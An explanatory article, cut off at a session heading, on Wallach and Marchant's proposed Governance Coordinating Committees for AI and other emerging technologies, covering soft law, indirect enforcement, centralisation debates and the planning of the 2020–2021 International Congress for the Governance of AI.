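# Wallach and Marchant's Governance Coordinating Committees for AI, and what became of them

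## The problem and the first design, 2013 to 2015

A Governance Coordinating Committee (GCC) is a proposed body that would follow every effort to govern one emerging technology, put the people behind those efforts in touch with each other, and look for risks that none of the efforts covers. The idea came from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University and director of its Center for Law, Science and Innovation, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist then at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. They outlined it in May 2013 in a talk in Phoenix, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, and in a book chapter of the same title. *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, set out the design more fully. The talk and the article used "Coordination" in the committee's name, which Marchant and Wallach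 later changed to "Coordinating". AI was only one of their concerns at this stage, alongside nanotechnology, synthetic biology, geoengineering and several other fields.

### Why regulation falls behind

The proposal starts from the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond. Marchant's usual example is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In a Carnegie Council essay, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), he recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

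Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that bind those they cover, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct, certification and similar measures that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Marchant's favourite example comes from stem cell research, where the top academic journals publish only scientists who can show that they follow agreed research standards. Scientists need to publish, so most have a strong reason to comply.

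Wallach and Marchant (2019), in *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*, put the pacing argument as a dilemma in which the public gets either no regulation or bad regulation. The procedures and safeguards of modern lawmaking take time, so rules tailored to a fast-moving technology will not be ready when its new applications begin to affect people. If a government rushes, its rules will probably be obsolete as soon as it enacts them.

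Nanotechnology illustrates only the first half of this dilemma, and slowness may not fully explain even that case. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives two other reasons why comprehensive AI regulation was unlikely. Governments hesitate to hold back an industry in which they compete with other countries, and many of the risks, including technological unemployment, lie outside the jurisdiction of any existing agency. These problems are different from slowness, since faster procedures would not make a government act sooner if it could already act but preferred to wait.

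Soft law avoids some of the delay because a standards body or an industry group can adopt a code quickly and revise it as the technology changes. Several groups can also try different codes at once, and codes can apply across borders and cover matters outside any agency's authority. Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution because only responsible companies comply, the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and firms sometimes use a code to appear to be dealing with a problem. In 2015 he and Wallach also conceded that soft law lacks the opportunities for public participation that formal rulemaking provides. They thought regulation must still play an essential role, but expected it to arrive late and cover too little.

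### The second problem: fragmentation

Any organisation can write a code of conduct, so a new technology soon attracts many of them. Marchant and Wallach's longest example in Issues in Science and Technology is American nanotechnology policy in the 2000s. Federal agencies worked largely through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which also convened meetings of interested parties. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran a Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies that published reports and held meetings of its own. The National Science Foundation funded university centres on nanotechnology and society in Arizona and California. The chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund jointly wrote a Nano Risk Framework, and other campaign groups issued recommendations. The standards bodies ISO, ASTM and IEEE each opened another forum for debating safety. Marchant and Wallach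 count over a dozen significant soft-law initiatives for nanotechnology, including a European Union code of conduct for researchers.

Wallach and Marchant grant that the variety of efforts was in some ways a strength, but they complain that nobody coordinated them, so recommendations conflicted, groups duplicated each other's work and good ideas got lost. They suggest that a coordinating committee might have brought the efforts to a critical mass. This is conjecture, and they do not cite a specific injury or accident that better coordination would have prevented.

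Fragmentation affects hard law too. Marchant and Wallach cite the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who found that the number of statutes and agencies dealing with biotechnology had confused industry and the public and made regulation less efficient. A single agency and a limited group of companies and campaigners could handle older problems such as asbestos in workplaces or the safety of medical devices. Even then, regulators struggled. For example, thousands of chemicals are on the market that nobody has tested or reviewed.

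Others had already called for coordinators in particular fields. Daniel Fiorino, a long-time Environmental Protection Agency expert, proposed a "Nano Stewardship Council" to serve as a neutral forum and clearinghouse. A presidential bioethics commission wanted a federal coordinating body for synthetic biology, and the law professor Ryan Calo wanted a federal robotics commission. Marchant and Wallach offered one model for all such fields and left open whether it should be part of government.

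### The committee

Under Wallach and Marchant's proposal, each GCC would be an "issue manager" for one technology. They compare it to an orchestra conductor, who keeps the players together without playing an instrument. Its staff would collect information on existing programmes, report gaps and overlaps, bring the interested parties together and give the press and public a source they could trust. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration looks after airspace, and a GCC for civilian drones might flag issues the agency would leave alone, such as privacy and surveillance. It would then consult industry, legislatures and advocacy groups on how to manage oversight of these issues and who should pay for it.

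On their slides in Phoenix, Marchant and Wallach described the GCC as "mandated to avoid regulation where possible". In the 2015 version, they specified that its staff would look first for soft-law measures and turn to legislation only after finding that every other option was insufficient or impossible to put in place.

The committee would have no power over regulators. Both versions warn it against usurping agencies' authority, and it could only point out gaps in their rules or ways they might work together. It would therefore have to rely on influence. A GCC that wanted an industry to police itself could tell companies that the alternative, a statute and an oversight agency, would probably be more bureaucratic and less adaptable. If the industry refused, the GCC could go to the legislature, and legislators would listen more readily because they knew it had tried everything else first.

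The threat works only if companies believe that a law might follow. Marchant thinks they sometimes do. In his Carnegie Council essay, he argues that makers of autonomous vehicles have a reason to follow voluntary guidelines because they want to keep governments from moving on to formal rules. But the pacing problem weakens the threat, because the slower and more reluctant the legislature is, the less a company has to fear from ignoring the committee. Marchant and Wallach do not discuss this tension, although their whole case for soft law assumes a slow legislature.

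They also wanted a GCC to help adjust the pace of a technology's development, much as economic policy tries to keep an economy from stagnating or overheating. Here too it could only persuade. To speed a field up, it could encourage coordinated research funding or bring companies together to resolve overlapping patents that block new work. At other times it might advise that society deal with a problem before companies release their products.

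Representatives of the GCCs for different technologies would meet in a council to compare successes and failures and to spot problems that cut across fields or arise where two technologies converge. Some GCCs would also need to work with similar bodies abroad, and Marchant and Wallach gave geoengineering as the example. International work was a minor part of the plan in 2015.

As a first step, Marchant and Wallach recommended pilot projects, with AI/robotics and synthetic biology as good candidates. Both fields were young and had not yet acquired many oversight bodies, regulatory programmes or hostile relations. They contrasted these fields with genetically modified food, where two decades of argument without a trusted convener had left the parties polarised. People join a coordinated process when they think it serves their interest, which is less common in a polarised field. It also helped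 that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had already raised concerns about AI. Marchant and Wallach noted that no regulatory agency had jurisdiction over AI's potential risks.

Choosing young fields for a pilot has the drawback that a coordinator has little to do where there are few programmes. The evidence that coordination is needed comes from crowded fields such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. A pilot committee would have had to establish itself early and wait for more programmes to appear. In AI the wait would have been short. By the time Wallach and Marchant published *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), governments were studying how to regulate AI, and many new alliances, campaign groups and research centres had appeared.

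### Precedents

Marchant and Wallach knew of no institution that had done everything a GCC was meant to do, but several had done parts of it. They thought the closest was the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON), which grew out of a research centre at Rice University in Houston in 2004. ICON brought companies, academics, officials and campaigners together to discuss the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials. It kept an online database of published studies and ran a wiki, the GoodNanoGuide, on how to handle the materials safely. By 2015 it was no longer active. It had concentrated on the science and on managing risks, and had given less attention than a GCC would to governance, including the various rules and voluntary programmes.

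ICON also had trouble with trust. Its main income was a fee of $50,000 a year from each industry member, and Marchant and Wallach mention briefly that this made some non-governmental organisations (NGOs) reluctant to take part. The reluctance began with the first meeting, which Pearl Chin, an investor with little patience for the critics, described in a November 2004 column, *Nanotech Environmental Activist Shenanigans*, drawing on a *Washington Post* report. Industry had given the council $500,000, and none of the three environmental representatives it had invited agreed to join. Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought the group meant well but worried that its funders would influence it. Scott Walsh of Environmental Defense attended to listen but declined to become a member. Pat Mooney of the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, objected that the council had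 members from Japan and France but was hardly international because it left out most of the world's poor.

Chin replied that companies have to fund such work, since nobody will buy products unless they are proven safe, and that the critics were free to raise their own money. She has a point that few others were likely to pay. Still, Environmental Defense was evidently willing to work with a chemical company, since it later wrote the Nano Risk Framework with DuPont. Its doubts in 2004 were about a forum that industry paid for, and a GCC funded the same way could expect the same doubts.

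Two other precedents each became the focal point for a technology without a formal mandate to coordinate it. They were the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology (2001 to 2007) and the Wilson Center's nanotechnology project (2005 to 2011), a partnership with the Pew Charitable Trusts. Both published influential reports, identified gaps in regulation and gave the parties somewhere to meet. Marchant and Wallach do not criticise either one separately, but they find all their precedents too limited in scope, visibility, participation or lifespan. The limit on lifespan plainly applies to these two projects, since each ended after about six years.

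To study a question, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, appoints a committee of 12 to 20 leading experts with no direct stake in it. They meet periodically over a year or two, partly behind closed doors, and write a report that all of them can accept. A GCC would instead be a lasting body that dealt openly with the interested parties, who might number in the hundreds, and tried to narrow their differences without expecting agreement. Marchant and Wallach thought a GCC could be candid about the cultural and political sources of a dispute, whereas the academies have to keep to technical questions and to what the experts agree on. But the academies' reports carry weight largely because their members are disinterested, and a committee of interested parties would need another source of authority.

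Nanotechnology already had several bodies doing some coordinating, and Marchant and Wallach observe that when a field has several coordinators, none of them can be the central hub. A new GCC could have become just another coordinator. Whether the others would defer to it depended on how much they respected it.

### Authority, members and money

On one of their last slides in Phoenix, Marchant and Wallach listed what they had not worked out, including authority and legitimacy, the choice of members, accountability, funding, and whether the committee should be governmental or private. Nearly the same list appears in the 2015 article, where they say they will offer only preliminary thoughts.

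Marchant and Wallach admit that their reasoning about a GCC's authority is circular. A GCC can influence companies, agencies and legislators only if they find it credible, which depends on its being useful to them and having a record of fair dealing. It cannot build that record until important people take part, and they have little reason to join a body without influence. Marchant and Wallach think that a committee could in theory build both credibility and influence over time, and that one started early in a technology's life would have the best chance. They also suggest that a GCC could borrow credibility from its founders. Retired leaders from industry, government, the military or academia might take up founding one as a personal mission, and a respected head would be critical. This could well get a committee to its first meetings, but the committee would depend on a few people's reputations,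 and a founder's prestige would not give companies a reason to accept unwelcome advice years later.

Wallach and Marchant say less about members and accountability. How leaders were chosen and how many staff were hired would probably depend on who funded the GCC. A steering committee of government, industry, NGOs, scientists and concerned citizens would help to keep it credible and relevant. They ask to whom a GCC would be accountable but give no direct answer, which is a gap in a plan for a body meant to influence which rules companies and legislatures adopt.

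Money was, in their own estimate, probably the hardest question. They set out four possible sources:

- Legislation could provide the funds, perhaps for a pilot. This would give a GCC official standing, but the proposal exists because legislatures are slow.
- A private foundation could pay. The Pew and Wilson Center projects show that foundation money can support influential work, and also that such work may end after a few years.
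- Government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry do at the Health Effects Institute.
- Industry members could pay fees, as they did at ICON.

Marchant and Wallach advise against relying on industry alone because of real and apparent conflicts of interest. As a partial remedy, they point to the cellphone industry, which has funded safety research through an intermediary. Neutral experts decide who receives the money, so the companies cannot reward convenient results. The shared model looks like the best answer to the complaints about ICON, but it has the same circular problem of influence and credibility, because a government agency and an industry must agree on the committee's value before it has done anything.

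The last item on the Phoenix list was "Too complicated? Hopelessly naive?", and Marchant and Wallach took up this objection again in 2015. They reply that governments and private institutions have managed complicated solutions to difficult problems once they fully recognised the need, but add with regret that this recognition too often comes only after a tragedy. That admission weakens their reply, because a GCC is supposed to be at work before the disaster, when by their own account the political will is usually missing. They argue more convincingly that a pilot in one or two young fields would risk little and would show whether the practical difficulties could be solved.

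Three years later, Wallach and Marchant were still asking who would fund a GCC, who would hire its staff and whether government would be involved. They had come to think that such questions had no single right answer and that a broad range of stakeholders should settle them while negotiating over an actual committee. Someone would have to convene and fund that negotiation before the committee existed.

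## The international version and how it was meant to work, 2018 to 2019

Marchant and Wallach designed the GCC for the United States, but they came to think that other countries would need their own committees and that something would have to connect them. In the spring of 2016, a project called Building Global Infrastructure for the Governance of AI (BGI4AI) set out to try the model internationally. Wallach and Marchant described the enlarged plan in their 2018 conference paper and provisionally named its central body the Global Governance Coordinating Committee (GGCC). A longer manuscript is a chapter of Wallach, Gomes and colleagues' *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the draft final report of a project at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Wallach and Marchant's four-page article appeared in the Proceedings of the IEEE in March 2019.

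### What the global committee would do and what it would leave to others

Wallach and Marchant argued for an international approach because AI's risks cross borders and soft law can apply across them. They also objected that industry leaders and researchers from Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea dominated the discussion. China was less active in international forums, even though Alibaba and Baidu already rivalled American companies. The Arab world, Africa and Latin America had yet to make themselves fully heard.

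The GGCC would take up problems that no country can solve alone. The main example is lethal autonomous weapons, which only an international agreement could restrict. Governments were already discussing these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Individual countries, or states and regions inside them, would continue to regulate self-driving cars, and many were already writing their own rules. A regional committee could serve several countries, and Wallach and Marchant suggest a Pan-Arab one.

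Many other problems need work at both levels. A country can in theory set its own technical standards and testing procedures, but most adopt those of international bodies such as the IEEE and ISO, and many cannot write other kinds of rules for themselves. The GGCC would publicise best practices for them. These might become de facto international standards, which national and regional GCCs could vary. The Hastings manuscript again uses self-driving cars as an example, saying that an international standard would protect people in countries that have no policy on them. Wallach and Marchant do not say what would happen if a national committee weakened a practice that the global one thought essential.

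Existing institutions in each industry would keep most of the work. Medicine, for example, already has a large body of law and ethics that would cover most medical uses of AI. A GCC might have to step in only when guidelines or court rulings conflicted. It would spend more of its time on problems too broad for any one industry's regulator, such as international security, mass unemployment and accidents that spread from one connected system to another.

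### Seven functions

Wallach and Marchant list seven functions for a GCC, some of them familiar from the 2015 design, and they expected the global committee to do similar work:

- Clearinghouse: it would collect and report in one place every significant programme or proposal for governing AI.
- Gap and overlap analysis: it would now look for inconsistencies among these programmes as well.
- Early warning: it would point out emerging problems that no programme covers.
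- Scoring: it would rate programmes on their metrics and on whether they meet their own goals.
- Stakeholder forum: it would give interested parties a place to discuss governance and produce recommendations, reports and roadmaps.
- Trusted public source: it would inform journalists, scholars and the public.
- Convener of negotiations: it would bring the parties together over a specific neglected problem and try to broker a joint programme.

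Scoring fits badly with the committee's other functions. An organisation may welcome a committee that publicises its code of conduct, but a low score would make the committee its critic. The committee would then have to act as an honest broker in negotiations that included organisations it had given low scores. Wallach and Marchant do not discuss this problem, although they note elsewhere in the paper that such organisations are sensitive to competition and will stay away from a body that seems likely to usurp their authority.

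The 2018 plan also changed how a committee would fill a gap. Under the 2015 plan, the staff were to try soft law before legislation. The 2018 plan had them first ask whether engineers could solve the problem or society could settle it by agreeing on a norm. For example, there is no right answer to how a self-driving car should behave when every option will kill someone, but a society can reflect on the question and tell manufacturers what it will accept.

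The Hastings manuscript also proposes oversight within companies. Each developer would set up a technology review board to consider worst cases, the fairness and privacy of its data, and who would be responsible if a system failed. Ordinary research ethics committees often miss these questions because an AI system may not affect anyone until the company deploys it. Since managers easily ignore review boards' reports, an AI ethics officer would be able to take concerns directly to the board of directors.

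Wallach and Marchant were less definite about how much power the committee should have. The 2015 version had no authority over regulators. In the manuscript, they write that whether GCCs need broad legislative and executive powers may depend on what other institutions take on. A committee with such powers would be close to a regulator and would probably need the slow procedures that the GCC was meant to avoid.

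### Indirect enforcement

Governments cannot directly enforce soft law, so the plan relies on indirect enforcement through pressure from insurers, buyers, funders, journals, courts or consumer-protection agencies. A GCC would bring these parties together and help them agree on a code to enforce. Wallach and Marchant also wanted governments to create new ways to punish those who break soft standards and cause harm. In many countries this would presumably require legislation, which would run into the pacing problem.

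#### The Federal Trade Commission

Their most developed example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which has long had the power to act against deceptive and unfair business practices. In recent decades it has used this power against companies that break their public commitments, on the theory that doing so misleads consumers.

Suppose a GCC helps makers of hiring software write a code that requires them to test for racial bias before each release. One company announces that it follows the code, then skips the tests to save time. The code is voluntary, but the company in effect made it binding on itself by telling its customers that it would run the tests, so the FTC can charge it with deception.

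A company can avoid this risk by not signing, or reduce it by signing only a vague code, since a promise to "strive for fairness" is very hard to break. Strict enforcement could discourage companies from joining, because signing exposes them to charges that competitors that haven't signed do not face. The FTC also has to learn of a breach and choose to pursue it. For other countries, Wallach and Marchant say only that similar mechanisms may be possible.

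The FTC has since taken a close interest in AI companies, though not clearly in the way this example needs. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the FTC had been investigating since 2023 whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law with ChatGPT. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to order seven companies to provide information about their chatbots. Such orders are used for market studies, which can take years, and do not charge a company with breaking a promise. But the agency can use what it learns to open investigations, Claims Journal explained.

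#### Courts

A private standard can matter in court even if the company being sued never agreed to it. In an injury case, the court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a respected standard can help define that. A company can use its compliance as a partial defence, and the plaintiff can use evidence that the company ignored the standard. Wallach and Marchant expect a standard to carry more weight the more widely people accept it, so a GCC's endorsement could add to that weight.

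This route works only for someone who has already been hurt, can show that the AI system caused the injury, and can afford to sue. It suits a car crash better than harm spread thinly over millions of people, such as political manipulation through social media. A court may also give a voluntary standard little weight. In the Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), an interview in English despite its title, Marchant said that a standard can "sometimes" be legally enforced this way, at least in the United States.

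#### Buyers

Large buyers can insist that suppliers meet a standard. Wallach and Marchant give the example of ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management. A company faces no penalty for lacking the certificate, but it may be unable to sell to governments and big corporations. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) similarly argues that soft-law standards can promote responsible purchasing of AI. Sellers can also put pressure on buyers. Marchant recalled in the Carnegie Council interview that some companies he dealt with as a regulatory lawyer had enforced soft law through their supply chains because they feared misuse of their products. He thought AI developers might do the same with their customers.

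Procurement does not work as a way to enforce a code when the buyer wants something the code forbids. Marchant gives the example of surveillance technology, which a company can sell profitably to many governments. Procurement also has little effect on products that consumers use directly, because no large purchaser sets the terms.

#### Insurers

Liability insurers learned from asbestos that they could not afford to cover unknown and potentially unlimited harm. Wallach and Marchant write that when nanotechnology arrived, insurers increasingly made cover conditional on a risk-management programme, which often included a promise to follow a voluntary code. A GCC could help insurers and AI companies choose suitable standards.

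Marchant later said that insurers had acted "instantly" on nanotechnology and had a huge impact on how companies handled it. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, give a less dramatic account, though they too expect insurers to become important in AI. The insurers Munich Re and Swiss Re and the Lloyd's of London market published early reports on the risks, but insurers mostly adapted their existing policies. Lexington Insurance did create a special policy for makers of nanomaterials in 2010, but had apparently stopped offering it by 2021, perhaps because nobody needed it, since no significant claims over harm to health had been publicly reported.

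An insurer has a reason to impose conditions only if it expects to pay for the harm. Some of the problems on Wallach and Marchant's list, such as technological unemployment, are unlikely to produce insurance claims. A very large AI company might also cover its own losses instead of buying insurance.

#### Journals, funders and research institutions

Journals could refuse papers that break a code, as stem cell journals do, and funders could attach conditions to their grants. Research institutions could require their staff to comply and have a review committee check that they do, much as biosafety committees oversee laboratory work. In his essay for the Hastings report, Marchant adds that universities could make compliance part of academics' annual evaluations.

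These methods suit academic science, where people depend on publications and grants. They are much weaker against a company that pays for its own research and can sell a product without publishing anything about it. The technology review boards and ethics officers were meant to do a similar job inside companies, but management would appoint and could overrule them.

Guidelines work best when following them benefits each company, for instance by making its products compatible with others. In his Carnegie Council essay, Marchant acknowledges that AI poses a harder problem, whichever route is used, because companies must be persuaded to accept guidelines that reduce their profits, such as a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people.

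### The survey of soft-law programmes

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, later examined how much AI soft law had any means of enforcement. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* describes their scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists in a field. They found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onwards, and classified each using up to 107 variables and themes. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism.

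The true share could be higher than 30%. Gutierrez pointed out in the Carnegie Council interview that some programmes may have mechanisms they never published, and that the search concentrated on material in English. But the researchers defined mechanisms broadly. *Soft law 2.0*, an essay about the project on the OECD's AI policy website, counts staff training, internal budgets and support from senior executives as mechanisms, along with verification by outsiders. A company can do most of these things without anyone else checking. Outside pressure of the kind Wallach and Marchant had in mind was therefore probably rarer than the 30% figure suggests. Tournas and Bowman found no examples of insurance in the database.

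Most of the programmes would also be difficult to enforce. About 79% were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle, and only 16 of the 634 were certification or voluntary programmes. Marchant told the Carnegie Council that soft law was in crisis, with too many principles and too little implementation.

The project also commissioned case studies of soft law in older technologies, which found a mixed record. Gutierrez identified three incentives behind the successes. Some organisations complied because they expected government to follow up with hard law, and others because they hoped to prevent it, as when the video-game industry created its own age ratings. Others saw a direct benefit, such as a better reputation or protection against lawsuits. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) argues that the incentive has to come first, because an organisation builds mechanisms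 only once it believes that enforcement serves its interests.

The researchers' remedy, which they call "Soft Law 2.0", is to build both incentives and mechanisms into every programme from the beginning. An AI code might come with outside certification, for example, or insurers might make it a condition of cover. In *Soft Law 2.0*, Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) call this an "agile and effective" approach to governing AI. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a code to work, but a company that publishes principles mainly to improve its image has no reason to add penalties to them, so others would have to press it to do so. A GCC might help if insurers, buyers and agencies were willing to listen to it.

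The database served part of the clearinghouse's purpose, and a university centre compiled it without a GCC. It also gives some support to the complaint about who writes the rules, since about 54% of the programmes came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, and the fewest came from sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The focus on English may have exaggerated the imbalance.

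### One strong institution or many

The main dispute about the design is whether AI needs a powerful central institution. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for an answer in the history of other international bodies. They class GCCs as decentralised arrangements, along with global standards and existing international law, and contrast them with proposals for a central intergovernmental agency. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue. By that definition, "decentralised" only partly describes the GGCC, which would centralise coordination but leave regulation dispersed.

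The case for a central institution is that it would have more power than many separate ones and cost less to take part in. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is strong enough that the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Environmental treaties have no central institution, and they have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a fix. A coordinating committee could have pointed out the conflict but not resolved it. When there are many institutions, poorer countries and civil society groups also cannot afford to send people to every meeting.

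However, Cihon and colleagues argue that central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. Trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, though powerful companies can afford to attend many forums. A central body that fails may discredit later attempts, and one that survives without achieving much may block something better. An agreement that everyone will join is also often weak. For instance, negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement cut its legal obligations so that the United States could take part.

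The history is less clear on whether separate institutions eventually organise themselves. Trade agreements did combine into the WTO, but this took decades. Having several forums lets governments and campaigners choose the one that suits them, with both good and bad results. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and won a treaty elsewhere, while rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to places where they could overrule poorer ones.

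Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial but that a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. This is very close to a GCC's clearinghouse and gap analysis, but they would give the job to an existing organisation, either the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the board that coordinates UN agencies.

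Other writers doubt that governments would accept a strong central authority. R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls a worldwide AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will hold back its own development while its adversaries continue theirs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some fragmentation regardless, because the United States, the European Union and China take different approaches. These are reasons to prefer a modest body like a GGCC to a regulator, but they do not show that a GGCC would achieve much.

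Wallach and Marchant insist that a GCC would support existing bodies, not compete with them. It would tell researchers about similar projects and show new standards to people who could adopt them. But the Hastings manuscript reports that Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the IEEE's standards arm, foresaw the IEEE itself taking on some governance of AI. The European Parliament had also proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, with some of a GCC's functions but more regulatory power. Wallach and Marchant thought this agency might well suit Europe but doubted it was right for many other countries.

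A GGCC would have had too little power to pose most of the dangers of a strong central institution or to offer most of the benefits. It would also have been one more forum for small organisations to attend. Its value would have depended on whether organisations like the IEEE found its services useful enough to cooperate.

Wallach and Marchant acknowledge in the manuscript that "to date no country has instituted a GCC." They report that people had discussed and praised the model at the UN in Geneva and the World Economic Forum in Davos, and had considered it for food security, biosecurity and the oceans. They thought it mattered more that the model's ideas were prompting creative thinking about governance than whether an institution with all the main features of a GCC ever existed. This is an odd position, since they had argued in 2015 that good ideas get lost when nobody coordinates them.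 They still wanted a real body and proposed an international congress to start one.

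## The International Congress for the Governance of AI, 2016 to 2021

Most of what is known about the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) comes from its organisers. Their accounts are good evidence of what they planned and said, but weaker evidence of how much support or influence they had.

### From workshops to a planning meeting

The Congress grew out of two projects that involved Wallach. One was BGI4AI, which he started with Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat who worked at the World Economic Forum and the Red Cross before becoming director of disarmament affairs at the UN in Geneva. The other was a series of three workshops at the Hastings Center, which Wallach and colleagues describe in their draft final report.

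In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gathered leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk committed $10 million there to AI safety research. Wallach attended, and noticed that few participants came from machine ethics or from the branches of engineering that study accidents. He and two computer scientists, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell, applied to the institute for money to bring these fields together. Marchant joined them as a fourth co-chair to cover governance. Their first workshop took place in autumn 2015 and the third in spring 2018, each with 20 to 25 participants over two days.

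At the first workshop, participants heard a brief outline of the GCC and discussed how it might apply to AI. By the third workshop, the organisers had decided that a pilot in the United States or the European Union would not be enough, and Wallach proposed an international congress in 2020 or 2021. The participants thought this too slow and unanimously asked for a congress within a year if possible. One of them said that "proceeding with too much care is the enemy of the good." The Congress held its only sessions in 2021.

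The organisers disagree about when planning began. According to one chapter of the Hastings report, BGI4AI proposed a congress in about 2017; according to another, Wallach proposed it at the workshop in spring 2018. ICGAI's website dates the start of planning to early 2018. Wallach said in March 2021 that planning went back five years, which would be 2016. These dates largely fit together if he was counting from the start of BGI4AI, the idea of a congress came a year later, and practical work began in 2018. In that case, preparing the Congress itself took about three years.

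On 26 September 2018, while the UN General Assembly was in session, about 70 people from companies and governance organisations met in New York to plan the congress. The hosts included BGI4AI, the UN's data initiative Global Pulse and the World Technology Network, which gives awards for work in science and technology. According to Wallach and colleagues, the attendees enthusiastically endorsed holding the congress in November 2019. They also proposed that it move towards establishing an international body to oversee AI governance. The Hastings account does not mention any promise of money or staff, and a company or government could endorse the plan without committing either.

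### The agenda

Wallach and Marchant originally wanted the Congress to prepare for a GGCC and to agree on preliminary guidelines for opaque algorithms. A machine-learning system may reach a decision in a way that nobody can reconstruct, which leaves investigators unable to find out what went wrong after an accident. The guidelines would specify when a system need not be transparent, what tests a risky system must pass before deployment, and where opaque systems should never be used. For example, they might exempt software that recommends films from transparency requirements and forbid the use of opaque software to decide prison sentences.

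Wallach and Marchant accepted that other bodies might already have written suitable rules, but the Congress would give countries and companies outside North America and Europe a chance to endorse or change them. Delegates would revisit the guidelines after a few years to make them more precise. This was a sensible first task because it was narrow enough for one meeting and would have given a new committee something definite to follow up. However, Wallach and Marchant did not explain how delegates would make decisions or whom they would represent.

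By February 2020 the agenda was broader. That month GoodAI, an AI company, and the City of Prague held a preparatory workshop in Brussels with Wallach, who joined by video. Officials from several departments of the European Commission took part, along with experts from member states and civil society. GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) lists four of the Congress's tracks that they discussed:

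- agile, cooperative and comprehensive mechanisms for international governance
- hard law and soft law
- AI and international security
- corporate self-governance and accountability

The Congress had other tracks, one of which may have covered opaque algorithms, but GoodAI does not mention any guidelines or other text for delegates to adopt. In the first track, a new international body was still a subject for discussion, whereas in 2018 the organisers had presented the Congress as the first step in creating one.

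The Brussels participants were less confident in soft law than Wallach and Marchant. They thought it worked in some countries and not in others, and suggested experiments that would combine its flexibility with the enforcement of hard law. They preferred standards from outside bodies such as ISO and the IEEE to self-regulation by industry, which they thought often fails. They also wanted ways to measure AI's effects, so that regulators could set clear goals and check whether a rule was working. They suggested that cities could test new rules as well as new AI systems.

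### The plan for Prague

The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore offered to host the Congress, but the organisers chose Prague. According to the City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress*, the city council approved Prague's part in organising it, and up to 450 politicians, scientists and other participants would meet in the National Museum from 16 to 18 April 2020. Wallach later said that the programme would have opened with a panel of AI researchers who had championed ethical concerns, including Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi. He said another panel would have consisted of very young thought leaders.

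The two conveners were the World Technology Network and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York non-profit where Wallach was a senior fellow. The network's founder, Jim Clark, had worked with Wallach on the Congress since 2018. ICGAI thanks 14 further partners, including the IEEE, the consulting firm PwC, the Club of Madrid (an association of former heads of government) and several universities. Prague is the only public authority among them. The list includes no national governments, UN agencies or any of the largest AI developers, although people from Microsoft and Google attended one of the preparatory workshops.

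The organisers held further planning meetings in New York and Geneva, and asked groups of experts to prepare proposals for Prague. In Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation*, the transcript of the first online session, Clark described three of these workshops. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, was the partner for one in Delhi, and the University of York's programme on the safety of autonomous systems was the partner for another in London. The Global Digital Policy Incubator hosted the third at Stanford University. About 50 experts helped develop proposals, and roughly a hundred people advised on the planning, before anyone knew whether the Congress would take place.

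### Cancellation and two online sessions

The organisers called off the April meeting about six weeks before it was due to open, as COVID-19 spread, and first moved it to October 2020. In Carnegie Council's May 2020 webinar *Agile Global Governance*, Wallach doubted that many people would be travelling by October and expected another delay, to May 2021. Digital Watch's *The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI)*, an outside events listing, gives the later dates as 13 to 15 May 2021. The organisers dropped those dates too and held an online series of two sessions instead, on 23 March and 13 April 2021.

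#### 23 March: cooperation between initiatives

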